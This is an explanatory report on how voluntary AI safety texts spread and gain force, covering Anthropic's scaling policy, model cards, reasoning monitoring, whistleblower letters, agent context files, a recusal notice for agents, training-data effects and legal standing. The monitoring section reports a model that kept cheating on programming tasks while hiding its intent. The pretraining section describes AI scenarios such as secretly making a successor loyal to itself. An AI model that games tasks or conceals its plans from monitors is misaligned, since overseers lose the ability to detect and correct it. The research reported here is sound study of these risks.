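In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to adopt METR's idea, dropped the most demanding part of it. Anthropic had already loosened its policy several times. In October 2024 it stopped treating early signs of self-replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, and replaced the evaluations it had specified in advance with a more general argument that a model was far enough from a threshold. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

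The 2026 version, a complete rewrite, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It gave three reasons. First, its tests could no longer show that some risks were low, but couldn't show that they were high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve.

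In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still commits to delaying development and release as needed in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when it has strong evidence that all such competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and it has not yet matched them.

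Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model and a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. Neither commitment requires Anthropic to delay, because its lead is too small for the first to apply and the rival's safeguards are too poor for the second. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but the policy leaves that decision to Anthropic's judgement, even in a race between a careful developer and a careless one, which was the case people worried about most in 2023.

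METR's original proposal had an exception for this case as well. A developer could carry on if others' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. These reports give outsiders more regular information than METR's exception would have, but they don't require the same embarrassing admission.

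Holden Karnofsky, whom METR thanked in 2023 for help with the proposal's framing and language, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He argues that a voluntary pause by one company was never a main aim of these policies, and that rigid promises about a fast-moving technology can force a company to spend its effort on the wrong safeguards. Critics reply that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding on the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If Anthropic's example helped to spread the promise in 2023, other companies may also follow its withdrawal.

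### Model cards

Model cards took longer to reach the law. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that a short document accompany every trained model. It would cover the model's intended uses, the data behind it, its performance for different groups of people, and its limitations. The paper went through peer review at a conference, but no standards body adopted the proposal and nobody had to follow it.

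The term "model card" makes this influence easy to trace. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to publish model cards describing a model's capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. The British government noted in the same year that leading companies were already using them. The Seoul signatories promised to report models' capabilities, limitations, and "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", which is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues had asked for, although the commitment doesn't use the term. SB 53, which does use it, requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model and lets the developer comply by including the information in a model card.

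Some kind of documentation would have appeared without the paper, since other researchers were proposing datasheets and fact sheets at about the same time, and engineers in older industries had long supplied specifications. The paper contributed a short template with a memorable name. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, then built the card into its pages, so that anyone who uploads a model sees a space for one. Mitchell went to work there in 2021.

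Developers who publish model cards often leave sections blank. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card, but those that did accounted for about nine-tenths of downloads. Developers mostly filled in the section that helps others to use the model and left out those that might discourage them from using it. About 74 per cent of the cards had something under training, 17 per cent under limitations, 15 per cent under evaluation and 2 per cent under environmental impact.

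Large companies have more staff to write model cards, but also more reason to hurry a release. Google had employed most of the people who invented model cards, yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's card only weeks later. Until then, users had no card to consult about the model's limitations.

### Monitoring what models write as they reason

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this gives people a chance to notice when a model plans something harmful. They thought developers could easily lose that chance, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it and still misbehave. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider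 them when deciding how to train and release models.

The position paper's authors include prominent researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, which makes it hard to say who influenced whom. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it explained why it did not apply such training to the chain of thought. In March 2025 its researchers reported an experiment in which they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The position paper therefore described a practice that at least one company already followed.

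The EU code lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an emerging safeguard, but its drafters did not get the idea from the published position paper, which came out five days later. They may have heard the argument from the same researchers. METR's template also includes the safeguard, but METR drew the template mainly from the code.

The evidence of influence is better for the request to measure monitorability. In December 2025 OpenAI published thirteen evaluations of monitorability, and in September 2026 it reported that monitorability had declined. By publishing an unwelcome result about its own models, OpenAI did part of what Korbak and colleagues had asked for. The evidence would be much stronger if a company delayed or retrained a model because its score had fallen. But developers have commercial reasons to accept a decline if the methods that cause it also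 make models cheaper or more capable.

### Employees' open letters

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity. They asked AI companies not to use contracts to silence criticism about risk, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. They also asked companies to support open criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

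Whistleblower clauses in AI legislation predate the letter, though it probably gave legislators a good argument for keeping them, and it attached people's names to the problem. SB 53, which seems to answer the letter, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law forbids what the company is doing. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, already had whistleblower clauses when it passed the California Senate in May 2024, before the letter appeared. By then the EU had also settled the text of the AI Act, which extends existing EU whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. OpenAI had begun releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements that May too, after journalists revealed the agreements.

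The July 2026 version of Anthropic's scaling policy matches some of the letter's proposals more closely than others. In it, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in a way that would discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. However, these reports go to people inside the company, such as the officer in charge of the policy, an executive who does not report to that officer, or in some cases a board member. The letter's signatories wanted reports to go to regulators and an independent organisation too, which would have given the company somewhat less control over what happens next. Anthropic's reporting process does not include this.

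A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026, and companies endorsed it. Their endorsements are weak evidence of influence, because a company can agree that the industry should slow down without slowing down itself. It is also too early to expect the letter's wording in a statute, since SB 53 became law fifteen months after *A Right to Warn* and two years after METR's proposal. Any government action in the first few months after July is more likely to have begun before the letter than to have resulted from it.

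### A proposal with little visible effect

People remember these cases because they all had some success, so studying only them could make it seem enough to publish a good text at the right moment. The Future of Life Institute's Safety Standards Policy suggests that it is not. It came out in autumn 2023, around the time of the British summit, so it had the same audience and deadline as METR's proposal. The institute was also better known than ARC Evals, having organised a widely reported open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

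It is hard to find anyone who adopted the institute's proposal for binding law and a compulsory kill switch. The British paper offered companies a range of voluntary processes. The Seoul commitments let each company set its own thresholds, with input from its government where appropriate. SB 53 does not require a kill switch. SB 1047 came closest, as it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the bill failed, and a shutdown requirement is an obvious enough idea that it need not have come from the institute.

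This doesn't show that the policy had no effect. A demanding proposal can make a moderate one look reasonable, and officials may have read the policy without saying so. The institute has had more visible success with a different kind of text, its AI Safety Index, which Stelling and colleagues list among earlier attempts to score companies. But the institute is well known, whereas anonymous texts such as *Three Principles of AI Agents* leave so little trace that nobody can tell how many failed or whether a programmer built one into a product.

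### What the successful proposals had in common

The most consistent feature of these proposals is that their authors were well placed. Christiano had a seat on Anthropic's trust, Mitchell worked at Google and then at Hugging Face, and the chain-of-thought authors worked at the companies they were advising. The signatories of *A Right to Warn* had been insiders too. An outsider with the same ideas would have had to get the companies' attention first. But this also weakens the case that the texts themselves had influence, because people in such positions can often change a policy by talking to their colleagues.

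Having a powerful sponsor made the biggest difference to how far a proposal spread. METR's proposal reached sixteen companies because two governments asked them to sign, and model cards reached thousands of small developers because Hugging Face included a space for model cards on its site. The Future of Life Institute was famous, but apparently no company or government was willing to put its policy into practice.

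Deadlines seem to help only when a sponsor sets them. The 2023 summit put METR's proposal and the institute's policy under the same time pressure, and only one of them made progress. A ready list of components was very useful once governments had asked companies to publish something by a certain date. Google DeepMind's timing before Seoul is the clearest sign of this. At least four signatories still had no framework in 2025, so companies can miss such a deadline without much consequence.

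Proposals with ready-to-copy text have a similar advantage, because an official or compliance team with a month for the task will usually start from an existing draft. METR provided sample language from the beginning, and Mitchell and colleagues provided a template. But the institute's policy was also fairly specific, so this can't be the whole explanation.

How much a proposal demands of a company probably explains its adoption better than any of these features. A company could adopt METR's proposal on its own, and at first it did not demand much. Anthropic says that it managed its third level of safeguards at reasonable cost. It dropped the unconditional pause when it expected the next levels to cost far more and doubted that its competitors would follow. Companies have adopted only the easier parts of other proposals. Developers fill in the training section of a model card but skip the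 limitations, and Anthropic accepted anonymous reports but kept them inside the company. The institute's policy had no easy part to adopt first, because its whole purpose was to give somebody else the power to say no.

Five well-known cases can't prove that proposals spread more readily when their first steps are easy, and coordination theory would have predicted this anyway. But if this is right, authors who want a proposal to spread have a reason to make its first steps easy, at the risk that companies will take only those steps.

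## Do developers and AI agents act on such texts?

Most self-published proposals never get sponsors like those behind METR's proposal and model cards. They depend on individual developers, who may act on them or copy them into an AI agent's instructions.

### Developers who read a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics to be "a basis for ethical decision making". In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code changes such decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked participants to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, saw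 a short version of the code and could open the full text.

Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, each describing a dilemma with two possible actions and an "unsure" option. Most came from questions that developers had posted online, on topics such as user data, code quality and honesty with customers. One resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car code, and respondents chose between copying data to a personal drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars emitted less pollution when their software detected an inspection.

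The code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any vignette. In the Waymo vignette, 84 per cent of professionals chose to stay late whether or not they had seen the code. In the Volkswagen vignette, 55 per cent of those who had seen it and 57 per cent of the others chose the same option. Excluding two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the background page did not change the result.

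The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, it had a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted the share choosing an option by at least roughly 27 percentage points, even before the correction for testing 11 vignettes. On the vignette about a duty to report, 71 per cent of professionals with the code and 59 per cent without it picked the same option, which could be chance or a modest real effect. McNamara and colleagues also measured what people said they would do, and people may give respectable answers with or without a code. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no ethical message.

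A later, somewhat larger trial had the same outcome. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see or not see a multimedia version of the ACM code. They found no measurable difference in how the two groups answered ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals. They describe their intervention as passive and suggest testing more active ways of teaching a code in future research.

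These trials can't show whether a lack of authority matters, because a professional body issued the code they tested, and in the 2018 experiment the fictional employer had also adopted it. If developers' answers barely changed under those conditions, an anonymous web page with similar advice would probably do no better. But the vignettes gave the code little chance to work as a focal point, because each participant decided alone, whereas the players in McAdams and Nadler's experiments wanted to know what somebody else would do.

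Research outside software is more mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code was present, and two in which it had no significant effect. In their own study, none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have built the cheating software, while students who didn't mention the story were significantly more willing to build it. The researchers did not choose who knew the story, so those who recognised it may already have cared more about ethical issues. Still, real cases might influence developers more than a code does, and a proposal might persuade more of them by describing an agent that had deleted a customer's database than by only telling them to avoid harm.

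### What developers write for their agents

Developers often put a coding agent's instructions in a *context file*, such as AGENTS.md. The agent's software gives this file to the model at the start of every session, whereas a person may never read a code of ethics. A developer could therefore give an agent a published safety rule quite easily by pasting it into the file.

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what developers put in these files. They searched 8,370 software projects to which coding agents had contributed and found 2,303 context files in 1,925 of them, or about 23 per cent. They sorted the contents into 16 kinds of instruction. Of the files they classified, 69.9 per cent covered details of how to write the code, 67.7 per cent the structure of the software and 62.3 per cent how to build and run it, but only 14.5 per cent addressed security.

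Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues conclude that developers use context files to make agents functional and include few guardrails. That is a fair reading, though the 14.5 per cent does not measure how many developers have adopted a safety proposal. A file that tells an agent to write code that resists hackers would presumably count as addressing security, even if it puts no limit on what the agent may delete. Conversely, a developer may restrict an agent through its permission settings and see no need to repeat the restrictions in a file. Still, the figure suggests that most people who write context files are thinking about getting the work done and not looking for a safety text to add.

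The files also tend to grow, because developers edit them in short bursts and mostly add instructions rather than remove old ones. The median file for Anthropic's Claude Code had 485 words and, on a standard readability test, was about as hard to read as an academic or legal document. A safety rule in such a file is only one of many instructions.

### Following the file and finishing the task

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, examined whether agents follow context files and whether the files help them succeed, and found different answers to the two questions.

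The study tested Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a smaller open model. One set of 300 programming tasks came from popular projects that had no context files. The other set had 138 new tasks, built from 12 less well-known projects whose developers had written a context file. Each agent attempted every task without a context file and again with a model-generated one. On the 138 new tasks, it also tried with the developers' own file. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests for that task.

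The agents mostly followed the instructions. For example, they used uv, a tool that manages Python software, 1.6 times per task on average when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and fewer than 0.05 times otherwise. These comparisons may exaggerate the file's influence, because a project that mentions a tool is also more likely to need it. But the agents also used such tools more often when they had a context file than when the researchers had removed it, which is harder to explain without the file's influence.

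Following the file did not make the agents significantly more successful. The developers' own files raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, while the generated files lowered it by 0.5 per cent on the popular projects and 2 per cent on the others. All three changes could be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Costs rose by 20 to 23 per cent with generated files and by up to 19 per cent with the developers' files, because the agents ran more tests and read more of the project. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder and that developers should include only minimal ones.

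The lack of improvement matters most to a developer who wants working code, but someone who wants safer agents will care more that the agents followed the file's instructions. A rule to ask before deleting anything is not meant to raise the success rate, and a hospital might willingly pay 20 per cent more for an agent that follows it. But an instruction to use uv hardly ever conflicts with finishing the job, whereas an instruction to stop and wait for approval does every time it applies. Gloaguen and colleagues did not test that kind of rule, and they leave security to future work.

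Other evidence on success and cost is unsettled. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) used two agents to compare ways of supplying the same kind of information, such as loading the whole file at the start or hinting where to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide from August, lists the findings of both studies as "null or conflicting". Khatri also mentions an earlier study of Codex agents that reported efficiency gains, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues found higher costs. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released several stronger models since the ones in the ICLR paper, so its exact figures may no longer hold.

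### A notice that asks agents to leave

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests an instruction that conflicts with an agent's task. It proposes the Recuse Signal, a notice that a server shows to connecting AI agents to ask them to withdraw. The notice consists of one line in a fixed format, which other software can recognise, and a short explanation in ordinary English. Like Koster with robots.txt, Munirathinam says that the signal is a request and not a security barrier.

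The signal is also a self-published proposal, but its author measured whether agents comply. Munirathinam points out that a similar proposal, for a file called agent-permissions.json, describes a format but reports no such measurement.

The notice for agents that are just connecting has three versions. "Deny" asks the agent to leave, "throttle" lets it continue at a slower pace, and "warn" lets it continue but asks it to acknowledge the notice. In the main test, Munirathinam told agents to log in to a server and check its free disk space. The task was harmless and the login details worked, so the notice was an agent's only reason to stop. Without a notice, agents completed the task in 98 of 100 attempts.

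With the "deny" notice, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each withdrew in all 20 attempts, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. Munirathinam left a fifth model, Llama 3.3, out of the combined figure because it registered the notice in only three of 20 attempts.

The milder notices, "throttle" and "warn", had no measurable effect. No agent withdrew in the 176 attempts in which it saw one of them, which is correct because neither notice calls for withdrawal. But agents that saw "throttle" sent about as many commands as agents that saw no notice, and none that saw "warn" mentioned it to the user. The task may have been a poor test of "throttle", because an agent can check disk space with a single command, which leaves nothing to slow down. In the Duke University study, web crawlers, which send many requests, often kept to a requested delay.

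Requests to stop were less reliable once an agent had begun its task, and dependable stopping required enforcement by other software.

The Recuse Signal was new, so the models must have worked out what to do from its words rather than from an established convention. The three notices differed only in the word that named the instruction, and the two models that always left at "deny" always carried on at "warn". By contrast, a crawler had to know the name robots.txt to look for the file. If agents can act on any clear sentence they come across, an author who wants to influence them may need less prior agreement on a format than Koster did. A fixed format is still useful for software that has to detect and enforce a notice.

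The samples are small. Gemini withdrew in 11 of 20 attempts, so its true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent. GPT-4o had withdrawn five times out of five in an earlier round, which would have looked like perfect compliance if Munirathinam had stopped there. The same person designed the notice and the test, and the main test used only one task. The models are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and all four models now have more capable successors. The rates varied so much even among these four that a server's owner can't assume an agent built on a newer model will leave when asked.

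### Could a text influence models through their training data?

A text might also affect AI systems even if no developer adopts it. Companies train language models on large collections of web pages, so a model may learn something about how an AI is supposed to behave from a published proposal.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how writing about AI affects the models trained on it. They compared four models whose training data differed in its content about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading commercial models have, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

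The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web data and the second on the same data with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the third and fourth on the ordinary data plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The third model's documents described AI systems doing harmful things, such as deceiving people or seeking power, while the fourth model's described AI systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

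Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action. In one, the AI is designing its own successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers had written matching documents for the 2,671 scenarios they drew from articles and similar sources, but none for the other 1,503, which they took from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any further training.

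| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about harmful AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios they didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that existing writing about AI makes models somewhat worse by default. The documents about harmful AI made only a small difference, and none on the textbook scenarios.

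Part of the effect survived *post-training*, the later stage that turns a model into a usable assistant. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on ordinary data chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the one trained on good examples. Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

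Choosing between two written options is very different from the work of a real agent. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their models were too small to use tools or carry out long tasks. They also left out some post-training methods that leading companies use, and lacked the resources to train each model several times to see how much the results vary by chance. The experiment is good evidence that large amounts of writing about AI can shift what a small model predicts an AI assistant will do. As the researchers say, it is not yet known whether this holds for much larger models after far more post-training.

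This result does not show that a single web page can do the same. The researchers wrote about 2,800 documents on good behaviour for each matching scenario, or some 7.5 million in all. A 1,000-word proposal is about 1,300 tokens, which would be roughly one part in 400 million of the training data for even these small models. The artificial documents contained more than four million times as much text as such a proposal.

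The kind of text matters too. The added documents, which included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction, described an AI system that faced a particular choice, did the right thing and had a reason for rejecting the alternative. A page requiring agents to get approval before any irreversible act contains no such story. A model trained on it might learn that people have proposed this rule but be no more likely to follow it.

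Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents might be enough to influence a model of any size. If so, dilution in a larger collection would be less of an obstacle, and a small number of pages could matter more than their share of the data suggests. But their experiment used thousands of documents per scenario, so it gives no evidence that a single document could be enough.

The experiment suggests that a proposal could more realistically influence models through training if a company chose to adopt one of its rules. The company could write thousands of examples of an AI system following the rule and add them near the end of training.

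## Can a voluntary text have legal effect?

A self-published proposal creates no legal duty by default. A developer who copies a rule from one into her agent's instructions and deletes it a week later has broken no law, and the rule's author can't sue her. A voluntary text acquires legal effect when someone who can create a duty uses it, such as the parties to a contract, a company advertising its products, a court or a legislature. Who wrote the text matters much more to some of these than to others. The law also differs between countries and between American states.

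### Contracts and public purchasing

A contract can require the supplier to follow a named text, a practice lawyers call incorporation by reference. The duty comes from the contract, so the author's standing is irrelevant. Traders routinely do this with Incoterms, which are rules on who pays for freight and insurance. The International Chamber of Commerce, a private business organisation, publishes them.

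The text must be specific enough for a court to apply. In *Shamil Bank v Beximco* (2004), the English Court of Appeal considered finance agreements under English law that were also subject to "the principles of the Glorious Sharia'a". The court held that this phrase was too general to bring any particular rule into the contract, although the parties could have incorporated specific rules by identifying them. A promise to follow "the principles of responsible AI" would probably fail for the same reason. The daily spending limit of 200 dollars in *KILLSWITCH.md* would be easy to enforce, but a ban on unapproved "irreversible" acts would not. The parties should also attach a copy of the text, since its author may change it or take it down.

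Public buyers have less freedom. Under EU procurement law, they may describe the performance they want or refer to standards, with European ones first in order of preference, and they must accept equivalents. A city could not simply require bidders to follow one person's checklist. But it could write the same requirements into its tender as its own, and their origin would not matter.

Government purchasing can also give official guidance much of the force of law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a draft study, describes Japan's guideline for government purchases of generative AI. Suppliers are subject to check sheets and to verification before release and after a major model update. The guideline binds only those who sell to the government, and it creates no duty that a court could enforce. Nonetheless,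 a Japanese expert told the researchers that recipients of ministry guidance understand it to mean "obey".

### Public claims

A company that falsely says it follows a text can be liable for the false statement, even if it had no duty to follow the text. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it presumes that an express claim matters to consumers.

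The FTC has applied the law against deception to voluntary codes. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser. The FTC alleged, among other things, that Google had misrepresented its compliance with a code of conduct written by the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade group. Google settled without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the point. The FTC could demand the penalty only because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. For a first deception it often gets only an order to stop, partly because the Supreme Court limited its power to recover money in 2021. State attorneys general can bring their own cases, and many state laws let customers sue too.

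Under EU consumer law, a trader misleads consumers if it advertises that it is bound by a voluntary code and then breaks a commitment in it, provided that the commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy. The code's owner can be any entity responsible for writing and revising it, including one with no official recognition. The law also forbids traders to claim falsely that a public body has endorsed a code. A company that called an individual's checklist an "official standard" could therefore break the law even if it followed the whole checklist.

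How a company words its claim probably matters more than whose text it names. "Our agents follow this checklist" can be tested, so it is much easier to disprove than "we are inspired by this checklist". In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because such codes express aspirations. That was a securities case, and a court might treat a specific safety claim made to customers more strictly. No court appears to have decided a deception case about a self-published AI safety proposal.

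### Evidence of reasonable care

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. A judge or jury decides how much care was reasonable, and common practice is only part of the evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tug owners did not supply them. The court reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A safety proposal that few people follow could support the same argument about AI agents if it described a cheap precaution before an accident happened.

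The author's standing matters more here than in contract or deception law. In *McComish v. DeSoi* (1964), New Jersey's supreme court let a jury consider construction safety codes that had no legal force, with help from an expert witness. It reasoned that such codes usually reflect a consensus in the industry. Under the federal rules of evidence, a lawyer who wants to use a published work as expert opinion normally has to establish that it is a reliable authority. A lawyer could probably do this for ISO/IEC 42001 but would struggle to do it for an anonymous web page.

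The author's standing matters much less if the defendant company has adopted the text, because a party that has shown it accepts a statement as true cannot easily object to it as hearsay. A text that nobody at the company adopted could still show that the company knew of a danger, if there is proof that its staff had read it.

American courts disagree about how much a company's own rules should count against it. California's supreme court held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that a jury may treat an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. But New York's highest court held in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. The New York approach avoids punishing companies for setting themselves high standards, but it also lets a company announce a strict safety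 rule, ignore it, and then argue in court that the rule was stricter than necessary. No court appears to have applied either approach to a self-published AI proposal yet.

### The privileges in the EU's AI Act

Standing matters most when a statute gives a text legal weight. The strongest privilege is the presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the EU AI Act. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, they write and adopt it, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) explain in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* that such standards are not mandatory. A company may prove compliance in another way, but it then carries the full burden of proof, whereas the regulator has to show what is wrong if the company follows the standard.

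A text must also be precise to have this effect. CEN and CENELEC want requirements to be "objectively verifiable". Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of an EU specification for medical tests, such as those for HIV, which fixes the number of experiments, whether experts or laypeople run them, and the scores a test must reach. The AI standards available in 2024 were far less precise. The standards writers were also reluctant to decide how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. Individual authors often answer such questions, but following their answers creates no presumption of conformity.

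So far the privilege has been of little use to AI companies. Schwab and colleagues report that no harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models exists yet. For high-risk systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delayed standards as one reason for amending the Act. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

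Until a harmonised standard exists, the provider of a general-purpose model may rely on a code of practice approved under Article 56 to demonstrate that it meets its duties. Schwab and colleagues point out that relying on a code does not give the provider the presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, on the ground that codes "have limited legal effect". The current code therefore commits only the companies that sign it, though the Commission can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

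A provider that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. It could use a self-published proposal for this, but it would have to justify the contents, and the author's name would not strengthen its case.

The 2026 amendments also contain a test that does not depend on who proposed a safeguard. They ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under the introductory recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A filter that an independent researcher described on a blog could qualify if it were among the best available and the provider could prove that it works. Recitals guide judges but create no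 duties, and no court has interpreted this one.

### Safe harbours in American states

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave recognised frameworks an unusually large role. A company that found and corrected its own violation had a legal defence if it also complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another "nationally or internationally recognized" framework for managing AI risk. The state's attorney general could designate other frameworks.

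Nobody ever used that defence. On 14 May 2026, weeks before the 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the replacement as a narrower law about transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a pending legal challenge by x.AI could also delay it. A company that planned its compliance around the old safe harbour may still find its risk programme useful, but can no longer rely on it for that defence.

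A Texas law with similar wording, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework.

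The law does not define "recognized", and no court appears to have interpreted the word in this setting. The word appears next to NIST's name, which suggests that the legislature meant established institutions. A lawyer could argue that thousands of users amount to recognition, but a company that relied on an individual's checklist would be taking a large risk.

A text that began informally can later be named in a law. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a listed framework. One of these frameworks is the Critical Security Controls, which began in 2008 as a volunteer effort to list the most important defences against hackers. By the time Ohio's legislators named the controls, however, a non-profit called the Center for Internet Security was maintaining them and many companies were using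 them.

### Recommendations from bodies with powers

Regulators can also give a recommendation force without passing a rule. Schwab and colleagues examined 382 provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, of which 181 were recommendations. They counted a recommendation as enforceable soft law only if its issuer holds enforcement powers; 55 met this test and 126 did not. They excluded voluntary industry commitments because the issuers have no mandate to govern, except where following a commitment creates a presumption of conformity with a law in force. They would therefore not have counted a text like *KILLSWITCH.md*.

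The clearest examples come from banking and finance. Financial regulators and other authorities in the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Britain and Israel issued guidance that created no statutory duty, yet the researchers coded much of it as enforceable. A bank that ignores its supervisor's advice can expect the supervisor to question it. The researchers coded none of the recommendations in India's financial guidance as enforceable, because the guidance came from an advisory committee and not from the supervisor.

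These figures do not prove that an issuer's powers make people comply, because the researchers built that assumption into their definition and studied documents rather than behaviour. By a stricter measure in the same study, only 32 of the 181 recommendations were benchmarks that a body with enforcement powers expects firms to meet or explain why they haven't. But the distinction is still useful for a self-published proposal. If a banking supervisor told banks to use an engineer's checklist, the banks would have a strong reason to do so because the instruction came from their supervisor.

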